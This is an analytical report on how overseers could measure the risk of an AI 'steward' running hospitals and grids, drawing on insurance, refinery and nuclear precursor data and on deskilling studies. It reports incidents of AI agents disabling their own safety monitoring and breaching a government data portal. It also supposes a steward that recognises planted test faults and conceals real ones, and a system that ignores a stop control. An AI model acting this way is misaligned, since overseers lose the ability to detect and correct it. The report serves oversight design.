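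Nobody knows whether losses from AI systems will follow a power law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses grow, because people use AI for more consequential work. An insurer normally reduces its risk by selling more policies, but if the tail of the loss distribution is heavy enough, each new policy adds more exposure to a ruinous loss than it adds in premiums. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, suggests a test that doesn't require estimating the tail. The evaluator describes a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that many services share, and asks whether the organisation could withstand it. A low average loss is not accepted as evidence that it could.

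### Records that only survivors can read

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to keep a record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of extinction from natural hazards. In their simplest model, a huge volcanic eruption occurs with probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among all the possible histories that end with people alive to look back, the share that contains an eruption is

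> PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If the chance of an eruption (P) is 50 per cent and the chance of surviving one (Q) is 10 per cent, then 0.05/0.55, or 9 per cent, of surviving observers have an eruption in their past. Survivors who inferred the risk from that share would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, Q would be zero and no surviving observer would have one in their past, whatever the risk. Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which scientists study largely through traces left on Earth.

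Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that long survival is evidence of low risk, since humanity would probably have died out sooner if deadly eruptions were common. Ćirković and colleagues maintain that, among histories of a given length with survivors, the true rate of eruptions tends to be higher than the observed rate. Thomas agrees, but argues that this bias and the evidence from survival cancel out. He compares the problem to estimating a coin's bias from many tosses while a dog sometimes barks at heads. Once the heads have been counted, the dog's silence adds no information about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. Likewise, once geologists have counted the eruptions, the fact that none wiped out humanity adds no information about how often eruptions occur.

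The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence, as a visitor from Mars could. It matters less for a steward, because the people who hand over power are alive beforehand and can work out then how likely they are to survive 20 years at each level of risk. If they do survive, Thomas's treatment seems right, but the evidence is only as strong as the factor of 1.2 above. The disagreement also matters less because most catastrophes would leave plenty of witnesses.

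A more ordinary kind of selection could seriously mislead governments. Suppose 100 countries adopt similar stewards, each with a 5 per cent yearly risk of collapse. After 20 years about 36 would have avoided collapse, and a government that looked only at those would think the system safe. Thomas makes the same point about diet. Finding ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food proves little about the diet. It would be much stronger evidence if ten young people who eat it were chosen at random and all reached 100. The fair test of a steward is to follow every country from the day of its handover.

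### A thousand decisions from one model

A steward can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced and still have much worse bad days, because its mistakes may come together. Let each of N decisions be wrong with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the decisions are always right or wrong together. The variance of the total number of errors is the sum of N separate variances, each p(1 − p), and a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

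> Variance = N p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Suppose doctors in the example country used to set 1,000 doses a day and got 5 per cent wrong, with each error independent of the others. The AI system gets 3 per cent wrong, but its errors have a correlation of 0.1 because every dose comes from the same model.

| Who sets the doses | Error rate | Correlation | Mean errors a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
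| Doctors | 5% | 0 | 50 | 7 |
| AI, if its errors were independent | 3% | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| AI, slight correlation | 3% | 0.01 | 30 | 18 |
| AI, correlation of 0.1 | 3% | 0.1 | 30 | 54 |

The mean number of errors falls from 50 to 30, while the standard deviation rises from about 7 to 54. A small correlation has a large effect on the spread because it adds to the variance for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of decisions. The 1,000 decisions have the same relative spread as about ten independent ones, since 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

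A day can't have fewer than zero errors, so with a mean of 30 the extra spread has to come from rare, very bad days. For example, there could be about 25 errors on 99 days out of 100 and about 567 on the remaining day, perhaps because a faulty update changed the dosing rule for a common drug. An auditor who checked 60 random days would have a better than even chance of seeing only good ones.

Whether this is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of errors in a day. If every wrong dose harms one patient and the harms add up, the AI system is better, since it makes about 7,300 fewer errors a year. The spread of errors across days matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors. For example, intensive care wards with 100 spare beds can treat everyone on a day with 50 serious errors, but not on a day with 567.

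*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay for a risk-management prize, applies the same formula to a simulated company whose 200 employees increasingly defer to AI. Conditions are normal in 92 per cent of quarters. In the other 8 per cent, an outside shock arrives just as the AI becomes less reliable, and employees make mistakes together because they are following the same advice. With no safeguards, average errors fall by 38 per cent and measured productivity rises by 54 per cent, but worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56 per cent. Using different AI systems at different levels of the company cuts the worst-case exposure by about 15 per cent. Requiring employees to record their own judgement before they consult the AI cuts it by 36 per cent, provided they can still judge independently.

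Hatmi rightly calls the simulation a stress test rather than a forecast, since much of the result follows from assuming that shocks and AI failures coincide. He also acknowledges that the evidence linking varied ways of thinking to independent errors comes from laboratory experiments, not working companies. Crises in the simulation are frequent enough that a long record would eventually reveal them. The chance of getting through two years without one is about 51 per cent, but for 20 years it is only about 1 in 800. Detecting rarer crises would require a much longer record.

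### Whether different models make different mistakes

Having several AI systems check one another is a remedy only if they fail on different cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The three most strongly correlated pairs each came from two different developers, so using models from different developers does not guarantee independence. Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent.

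Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found similar correlations among 15 models, of 0.46 on a mixture of easier questions and 0.38 on a harder set. This is probably partly because models tend towards the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of benchmark questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

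Even accurate correlations between pairs of systems don't determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three systems are each wrong on half of all questions. If the number that are wrong is always zero or two, with every combination equally likely, the three never fail together. If it is always one or three, again with every combination equally likely, they all fail on a quarter of the questions. In both cases every pair is uncorrelated. Chen proves the general result and shows that it matters in practice. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent is only 17 of 330 problems. A few of them may have had faulty answer keys, which would cause every model to be marked wrong, and newer models may solve others.

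These three studies compare different models on the same question. None of them measured the ρ in the dosing example, which describes one model's errors on different patients. That ρ could be close to zero on most days and close to one after a bad update. A hospital could estimate it from its own logs by checking whether errors cluster by day, drug or software version, but the logs would not include kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

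### If the steward makes catastrophe less likely

Human governments start wars and miss epidemics, and human operators cause blackouts. An AI steward might do these things less often, and refusing to trust it would then leave people in more danger. Critics of the steward can't rely on 20 years without a catastrophe either, because such a record is poor evidence of whether risk has risen or fallen.

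It could take generations of outcomes to show whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen. Clauset tested whether the decades after the Second World War show that large wars have become less likely. There were five large wars between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years before 1940. But even if the underlying risk never changed, there is a 62 per cent chance of a stretch at least that peaceful somewhere in the record. The pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years to become statistically convincing. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but says any change can't have been dramatic.

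Studying the causes of catastrophe would give better evidence. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers now learn more about the danger from asteroids by searching for them than by counting old craters. To assess the risk of a blackout, engineers could list the ways a grid can fail and measure how the steward has changed each one, including any new way for everything to fail together. NASA used this approach to show that it had cut the Shuttle's risk almost tenfold by the end of the programme, which it could not have shown by counting safe landings.

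Such calculations usually leave out some of the risk, especially for new systems. Benjamin and colleagues compared early and mature risks in several technologies and found that the total initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz rockets and about three times for the American Atlas. Nuclear reactors have suffered core melts about four times as often as the first full assessment predicted. So if the human-run grid has a yearly risk of 1 per cent and engineers calculate 0.1 per cent for the steward, a realistic figure for the steward might be 0.3 to 1 per cent. At the upper end, the steward would be no safer than the human-run grid.

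The Delta rocket was an exception, with almost no excess risk at the start. Its designers had kept the parts of an earlier rocket that worked and replaced the ones that failed. A steward that took over a proven grid piece by piece would likewise need a smaller margin than one that redesigned it. For most rockets, the total risk halved only after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed the faults that failures revealed. A country can't learn about catastrophic blackouts that way, but it can check the engineers' figures against precursors, which are far more frequent.

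## Counting near misses and testing safeguards

Oil refineries and nuclear plants can run for decades without a disaster, but every year they have leaks, failed alarms and overdue inspections. These precursors are common enough to count, so an industry that records them has data before a disaster happens. But it has to choose the right precursors to track, which the oil company BP failed to do for years.

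### Falling injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, contract workers at BP's refinery in Texas City went to a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record. Shortly after they got back, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2012).

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, describes the causes in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Workers restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without letting any out. About 15 minutes before the explosion, the control system showed a level of 2.4 metres when the true level was 48 metres. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The liquid formed a vapour cloud,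 which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, some of which BP had placed only 37 metres from the base of the stack.

The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and the tower had overfilled to some degree during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated. The start-up went ahead even though staff had reported that the level gauge was faulty.

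At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases). BP took improving injury rates as a sign that the risk of a major accident was under control. But most refinery injuries come from falls, vehicles and other everyday hazards that have little to do with explosions.

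BP also had better figures, including the number of leaks at Texas City, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. If leaks are independent, the difference between the first two counts would have a standard deviation of about √(399 + 493), or 30, by chance alone. The actual rise of 94 was about three times that, so a single year was enough to show that something had changed. The refinery also had 1,788 overdue inspections in 2004. The Baker panel concluded that BP either did not understand what such figures implied or did not accept it. Yet after three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP had told the British regulator that injury figures could give "a false sense of security".

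The leak figures were weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight. BP decided in 2003 to monitor leaks across the company, so part of the later rise may be due to better counting. The much smaller Toledo refinery had 99 leaks in 2005, over five times as many as the next highest of BP's other refineries, without an explosion on the scale of the one at Texas City. A rising count was a good reason to inspect Texas City urgently, but no one could have known from it that the refinery was about to explode.

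### The same emphasis on Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Company executives had flown out that day partly to praise the crew for having no lost-time injuries, as EHS Today reports.

BP had added some process safety measures by then. CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists the figures that BP compiled for its Gulf operations in 2009, which include leaks and oil spills alongside injuries. But the entries for overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risk and the resulting repairs had no numbers. BP also had no entry for well kicks, in which oil or gas pushes into a well unexpectedly, although several rigs working for it had experienced them. An uncontrolled kick can become a blowout, and a blowout destroyed the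 rig at Macondo. Employees' performance goals included injury rates but left out several of the other measures. The vice president in charge of drilling had targets for cutting costs but none for process safety.

Six weeks before the disaster, the crew had been slow to respond to a kick in the same well. According to the CSB, BP investigated only the geology, to save drilling time, and the evidence suggests that the rig's owner, Transocean, made no changes as a result.

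The regulator had also been looking at injuries. Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012) reports that BP was a finalist for a government safety award, and that BP and Transocean had won 15 such awards, under criteria that focused on personal safety.

### Choosing events that are frequent enough

Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, argues that BP's injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion at Texas City because it measured personal safety rather than process safety. A leading indicator of personal safety, such as the number of people who had attended a course on preventing falls, would have been just as uninformative about that risk. The common conclusion that BP relied on lagging indicators when it needed leading ones therefore confuses two distinctions: whether an indicator is leading or lagging, and whether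 it concerns personal or process safety. The Baker panel itself criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but then recommended one as its most important new measure: a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries.

Hopkins doubts that it is worth defining "leading" and "lagging" precisely, because different authorities use the words in incompatible ways. A leak comes after a pipe has worn out but before any explosion, so it can count as either.

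His practical test is whether the events happen often enough to have a meaningful rate. Deaths may be frequent enough across a whole industry, but a single site can go years without one, so its managers need to count something more common. They should choose the events closest to disaster in the chain of causes that still happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. If coal mines where thousands of people die each year held more safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that the mines had become safer.

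There are three ways to measure a safeguard such as an alarm: count how often it fails in use, how often it fails a test, or how often its tests are late. Hopkins prefers counting failures in use, where they happen often enough to measure, because each one brings the plant closer to an accident. Late tests are the least direct measure, because the timing of a test doesn't show whether the alarm works.

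Late tests are also easier to manipulate. A manager with a target for the number of people trained can shorten the course and meet the target in good conscience, but hiding equipment failures takes some dishonesty. At Texas City, half of most workers' bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety, measured by injuries. Reported injuries fell to a third of the industry average, so even a small reward can change the reported number it depends on.

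Some precursors are too unusual to include in a count. Part of a gas plant at Longford, Australia, became abnormally cold before the plant exploded. Hopkins says managers should have treated this as a warning, even though a single event could not show a trend. A steward's overseers would likewise need someone to read individual reports as well as the totals.

### Four tiers for refineries

After Texas City, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to write a standard for process safety indicators. The institute published it in 2010 as API 754. It has four tiers:

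- **Tier 1:** a release with serious consequences, such as an explosion that kills a worker.
- **Tier 2:** a release with lesser consequences, such as a leak that causes a burn needing medical treatment.
- **Tier 3:** a challenge to the safety systems, such as a tower filling beyond its safe limit.
- **Tier 4:** a weakness in how the site maintains its safeguards, such as overdue inspections.

The Texas City explosion would have been a tier 1 event, and the high levels during earlier start-ups would have been tier 3.

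CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* praises the framework but lists nine shortcomings. The most serious is that a single site, and perhaps most companies, will have too few tier 1 and 2 events to measure performance. If a refinery's true rate doubled from two such events a year to four, it would need about six years of data at each rate to have even odds of detecting the change at two standard errors. Tiers 3 and 4 have more events, but the standard doesn't define them uniformly, so nobody can compare companies. The standard also omits many small leaks that stay below its thresholds because the safeguards worked, and it does too little to protect employees who report near misses. The union had left the drafting committee in 2009 to protest the number of votes management held.

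The institute issued a third edition in 2021, and the CSB closed its recommendation the next year as an "acceptable alternative". The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* still describes tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for public reporting and tiers 3 and 4 as intended for internal use at each site. So outsiders mostly see the events that come last and are too rare to show a trend.

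One reasonable argument for keeping the lower tiers internal is that uniform definitions are hard to write. The Baker panel found that BP's Whiting refinery had 881 overdue piping inspections in 2004 if counted by whole piping system, and 60,030 if counted by each point where inspectors measure pipe thickness. Publishing either figure beside another refinery's would mislead people unless both refineries had counted the same way.

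### Putting a probability on a near miss

Near misses also differ greatly in how close they came to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore estimates how likely each event was to lead to core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If an event occurred that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

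Take an invented plant with two emergency generators. Each fails 3 per cent of the time when needed, and both fail together 0.3 per cent of the time, partly from shared causes. If both fail, backup cooling fails 10 per cent of the time, and the core is then damaged. When a storm cuts off outside power, the probability of core damage is

> 0.003 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,300

Now suppose there is no storm, but a test finds that one generator has been broken for three months. With only one generator left, the probability of core damage in a power cut would have been 0.03 × 0.1, or 3 × 10⁻³. If there is a 1 per cent chance of losing outside power in any three months, the broken generator raised the risk by

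> 0.01 × (3 × 10⁻³ − 3 × 10⁻⁴) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 37,000

The NRC classes a fault as a precursor if it raises the risk by at least 1 in a million. For events that could start an accident, the threshold varies by plant and can be higher. Precursors that raise the risk by at least 1 in 10,000 are "important", and those that raise it by at least 1 in 1,000 are "significant" and are used in reports to Congress. The storm in the example would be an important precursor and the broken generator an ordinary one.

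In August 2020, high winds cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, and its emergency generators started. Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, puts the probability of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,250. The preliminary estimate in NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* was 1 in 1,000, mostly from scenarios in which the plant lost all power. A modest revision therefore took the event out of the top category, "significant", so a fixed threshold shouldn't alone determine whether an event gets attention.

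The programme covers every commercial reactor in the country. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts screened 165 reports from plant operators, examined 24 closely and found nine precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a fault that no operator report covered. Over ten years there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any decade of the programme. Two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, but counting events alone would have given them less than 3 per cent of the weight.

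Hunter takes the lack of a statistically significant upward trend as a sign that oversight works, but with about seven precursors a year, only a large change would be significant. Emergency generator failures accounted for 16 precursors in the latest three years, matching the highest three-year total on record, yet the trend over the decade was not significant. The probabilities also depend on models that include only the routes to core damage that engineers have thought of.

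### The same measures for an AI steward

An AI steward's overseers could collect similar data at four levels. The table gives examples from the hospitals and power grid of the example country.

| Level | Hospitals | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | A faulty dosing rule injures patients | A wrong command blacks out a city |
| Near misses | A pharmacist notices the faulty rule before anyone takes the drug | The system clears an overload with seconds to spare |
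| Failed safeguards | The dose alarm stays silent when it should sound | Operators press the stop control and the system keeps sending commands |
| Overdue tests or repairs | The alarm's monthly test is three weeks late | A known fault in the stop control is past its repair date |

Overseers of a steward could easily repeat BP's mistake. A steward will produce plenty of data on everyday errors, such as permits sent to the wrong address or single doses that are slightly too high. Those errors matter to the people they affect, but overseers can learn little from a decline in them about the risk that one bad update will reach every hospital. To track catastrophic risk, they should count faults by how far they could have spread. By that measure, a wrong rule that reached 40 hospitals before anyone noticed is a more serious warning than a wrong dose for one patient, just as a leak at a refinery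 is a more serious warning than a fall on a staircase.

They could weight these events as the NRC does. Suppose every update to the dosing rules passes three checks, and that four times a year a dangerous one gets past the first two before the third stops it. If the third check misses 5 per cent of such updates, and doctors fail to notice 20 per cent of those in time, the expected number of national dosing disasters is

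> 4 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years

Because four events is a small sample, the true yearly average could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten, which puts the yearly risk between about 1 and 10 per cent. Even so, one year of near misses gives a tighter upper limit than 20 years without irreversible harm, which are consistent with a risk of up to 14 per cent.

The result depends on the 5 and 20 per cent figures being right. Engineers can measure the first by feeding faulty updates to the third check in a copy of the system. They should use faults that have got past the first two checks, because a check that catches 95 per cent of ordinary faults may catch far fewer subtle ones. The second figure is harder to measure, since doctors who know about a drill will probably look more carefully.

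Nuclear analysts have detailed models of each plant and decades of equipment data. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI system that runs a country's hospitals, so early estimates would be rough and miss some kinds of failure. Analysts could still use these estimates to rank events by danger, which a simple count doesn't allow.

### What AI developers reported in 2026

Some of the data for such a system now exist. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) covers two more that OpenAI described soon afterwards, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Those two would count as failed safeguards and should carry extra weight, because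 weak monitoring makes other misbehaviour harder to detect.

Publishing such cases is valuable, but nobody can turn 19 cases into a rate without knowing how much work the agents did and how thoroughly the developer searched. Most of the cases date from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or the developer may have had more time to find and publish what happened then.

Reports can also arrive late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). A minor breach is still a precursor if a serious one could happen the same way. If a steward's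 developer released a new version every six months, a three-month reporting delay would last half of the affected version's time in service.

Legal deadlines are much shorter. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours. These laws would help with serious incidents that a developer knows about, but the deadlines run from discovery, so they don't speed it up. A report to an American state also doesn't reach a foreign government unless somebody passes it on. Because the laws cover only critical incidents, they also leave out most near misses and late repairs, which are numerous enough to show a trend.

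The example country would therefore need a broader rule. Hospitals and grid operators could report every near miss and failed safeguard directly to an independent office within days, without waiting for the developer to decide whether it was critical. Most of these events would turn out to be harmless. The NRC's analysts screened out 85 per cent of their reports in 2024, but reviewing them all seems worthwhile to find the other 15 per cent.

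### When the count depends on who reports

The main weakness of incident counts is that they mix how often something goes wrong with how often somebody reports it. A hospital that encourages its staff to speak up may look more dangerous than one where staff keep quiet. At Texas City, some workers feared retaliation for reporting safety problems, according to the CSB. Maintenance measures have the same weakness. BP's figures for its Cherry Point refinery showed no overdue inspections in 2002, but a BP audit from that year, cited by the Baker panel, found 89 safety valves, 81 vessels and 37 tanks past their inspection dates.

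Seeded tests help to separate the two. An independent team plants a known number of harmless faults in the system, without telling the staff which ones they are, and records how many the staff report. If the staff report the same share of real faults, then

> estimated real faults = real faults reported ÷ share of planted faults reported

Suppose reports of real faults in the example country's hospitals rise by 60 per cent in a year, from 30 to 48. The team plants 50 faults each year, and staff report 15 of them (30 per cent) in the first year and 30 (60 per cent) in the second. Dividing the reports of real faults by these rates gives an estimated 100 real faults in the first year and 80 in the second. Fifty planted faults a year are enough to show that reporting improved, so an administrator could stop treating the rise in reports as proof that the hospitals had become more dangerous. They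 are too few to establish that the number of real faults fell.

The programme has to be fixed in advance. If managers choose how many faults to plant and how hard they are to spot, they can improve the score by planting easier ones. The independent team should keep the number and difficulty the same from year to year, replace faults that staff have come to recognise, and publish every result. Scheduled equipment tests are also fixed in advance, so they can reveal faults without anyone having to volunteer them. At the Waterford nuclear plant in 2024, an emergency generator failed during a routine 24-hour test, and analysts provisionally counted the failure as a precursor lasting 94 days.

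Planted faults have to resemble real ones, and people can only plant kinds of failure they have imagined. If an AI steward is itself under test, it may also recognise the planted faults. It could then report every one while missing or concealing real ones, and the formula would make the hospitals look safer than they are. The team should therefore keep its plans on computers the steward can't read, and have people check a random sample of ordinary decisions for faults, including any the steward didn't report. If the steward reports nearly all the planted faults but few of those found in the sample, the planted faults are too easy to spot or the steward can tell them from real ones.

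## Testing what people can still do without AI

Staff can report a planted fault only if they notice it, and they can take over from a failed system only if they still know how to do its work. Neither ability shows up in death rates or incident counts, so somebody has to test both directly.

### Why good results with AI hide the loss

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured how well people's performance with AI predicts their performance without it. They gave 124 people timed logic puzzles in three phases. In the middle phase, some people could spend points on hints from a simulated AI that was always right. The researchers used each person's speed in that phase to predict their speed in the last phase, when nobody had hints. The predicted speeds were too high for people who had used hints and too low for people who hadn't.

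In the last phase, people who had been offered cheap hints were as accurate as those offered none, but they took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. An examiner who recorded only accuracy would have missed this difference in speed, which could matter a great deal in an emergency ward.

Doing worse without AI than with it doesn't prove that anyone has lost a skill. Suppose doctors find growths in 40 per cent of patients with AI and 30 per cent without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this ten-point gap the tool-removal cost, and it may only mean that the AI is useful. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a quantity that does measure a loss, which they call the skilling effect:

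> skilling effect = average unaided result after using AI until now − average unaided result after never using AI

If similar doctors who never had AI also find growths in 30 per cent of patients, the skilling effect is zero. If they find them in 35 per cent, using AI has lowered the other doctors' rate by five percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it.

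If a steward serves everyone, soon nobody who has never used it will be left for comparison. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising when each person starts and stops using AI, while some people use it throughout and others never do. A government could do this only while it was introducing the system. The method also assumes that the system stays the same during the trial, which would not be true if new versions came out frequently. The next best comparison is with people's unaided scores from before the handover.

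Examiners should keep the kinds of task and the difficulty the same but use new cases, because people may remember the old answers. Trattner also recommends a delay between using the AI and taking the test, so that examiners don't mistake a brief effect for a lasting one.

### Skills that experienced people lose

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which in late 2021 introduced an AI system that draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations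 they did without AI in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Something besides AI may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference can't explain the fall. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, relay another objection, that secondary measures such as the number of adenomas per examination did not decline significantly. But that number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as in the main result. The study was probably too small to confirm this decline. More reassuringly, doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

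*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial with 13 doctors in Norway, who each worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth, including adenomas) at least 5 millimetres across.

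| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly. These results may differ from the Polish study's because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would fit Budzyń and colleagues' explanation, reported by Scientific American, that doctors who use AI continuously become less motivated and less focused. Doctors could probably regain focus faster than they could relearn forgotten knowledge.

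The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a real fall of four or five points would be consistent with both studies. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group. By the usual formula, that gives about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a five-point change within one group, and an 80 per cent chance would take about 1,370 examinations per phase. The less experienced doctors also had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown whether it did.

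In both studies, doctors still steered the camera and watched the screen, so they kept practising most of the skill with the AI on. A steward that read every scan would leave them much less to practise. Airline pilots are a closer comparison because automation has taken over whole parts of their job.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) switched off. Even so, most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them practised. Only one pilot completed that task without a significant error, and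 seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles.

Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that found the same pattern: pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. If this holds in other professions, examiners should start by testing diagnosis and planning. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their own 16 pilots, so they could only infer a loss from the pilots' training. They also warn that hand skills may last only in people who had mastered them.

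### Skills that learners never acquire

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the largest, people practised fractions either alone or with a chatbot that would give the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had practised with the chatbot solved 71 per cent of them, and those who had practised alone solved 77 per cent. In a smaller trial on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

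Lower effort may explain part of the difference. In the reading trial, people who had been given the chatbot skipped 8 per cent of the final questions, against 1 per cent for the others, and nobody's pay depended on getting answers right. An earlier fractions trial had found a larger gap, of 57 to 74 per cent, but its design probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with a chatbot could pass that check by copying its answers. The larger trial used an unaided pretest instead.

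The harm was concentrated among the 61 per cent of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as those who had worked alone. This doesn't show that hints are safe, because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. Those who had ignored it solved 89 per cent, far more than people who never had it. Ignoring the chatbot would not have improved their fraction skills, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though an easy pretest had shown no significant difference.

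Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, give stronger evidence that the way people use AI matters. In a randomised experiment with 704 people, they showed some learners how much help they had been asking for and explained what that meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved the odds that learners asked for complete answers, and it raised their odds of success on the later unaided test by about half. Offering points for doing more of the work alone had no detectable effect on either outcome.

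Over longer periods the harm may be larger. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months as they took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18 per cent and homework took 30 per cent less time, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores fell by 18 per cent in the high-school entrance exam and 24 per cent in the college entrance exam, and the full loss took about two years to appear. A school that tracked only homework would have thought its students were improving. The fall in monthly exam scores was visible about a year and a half before the full loss in entrance exam scores.

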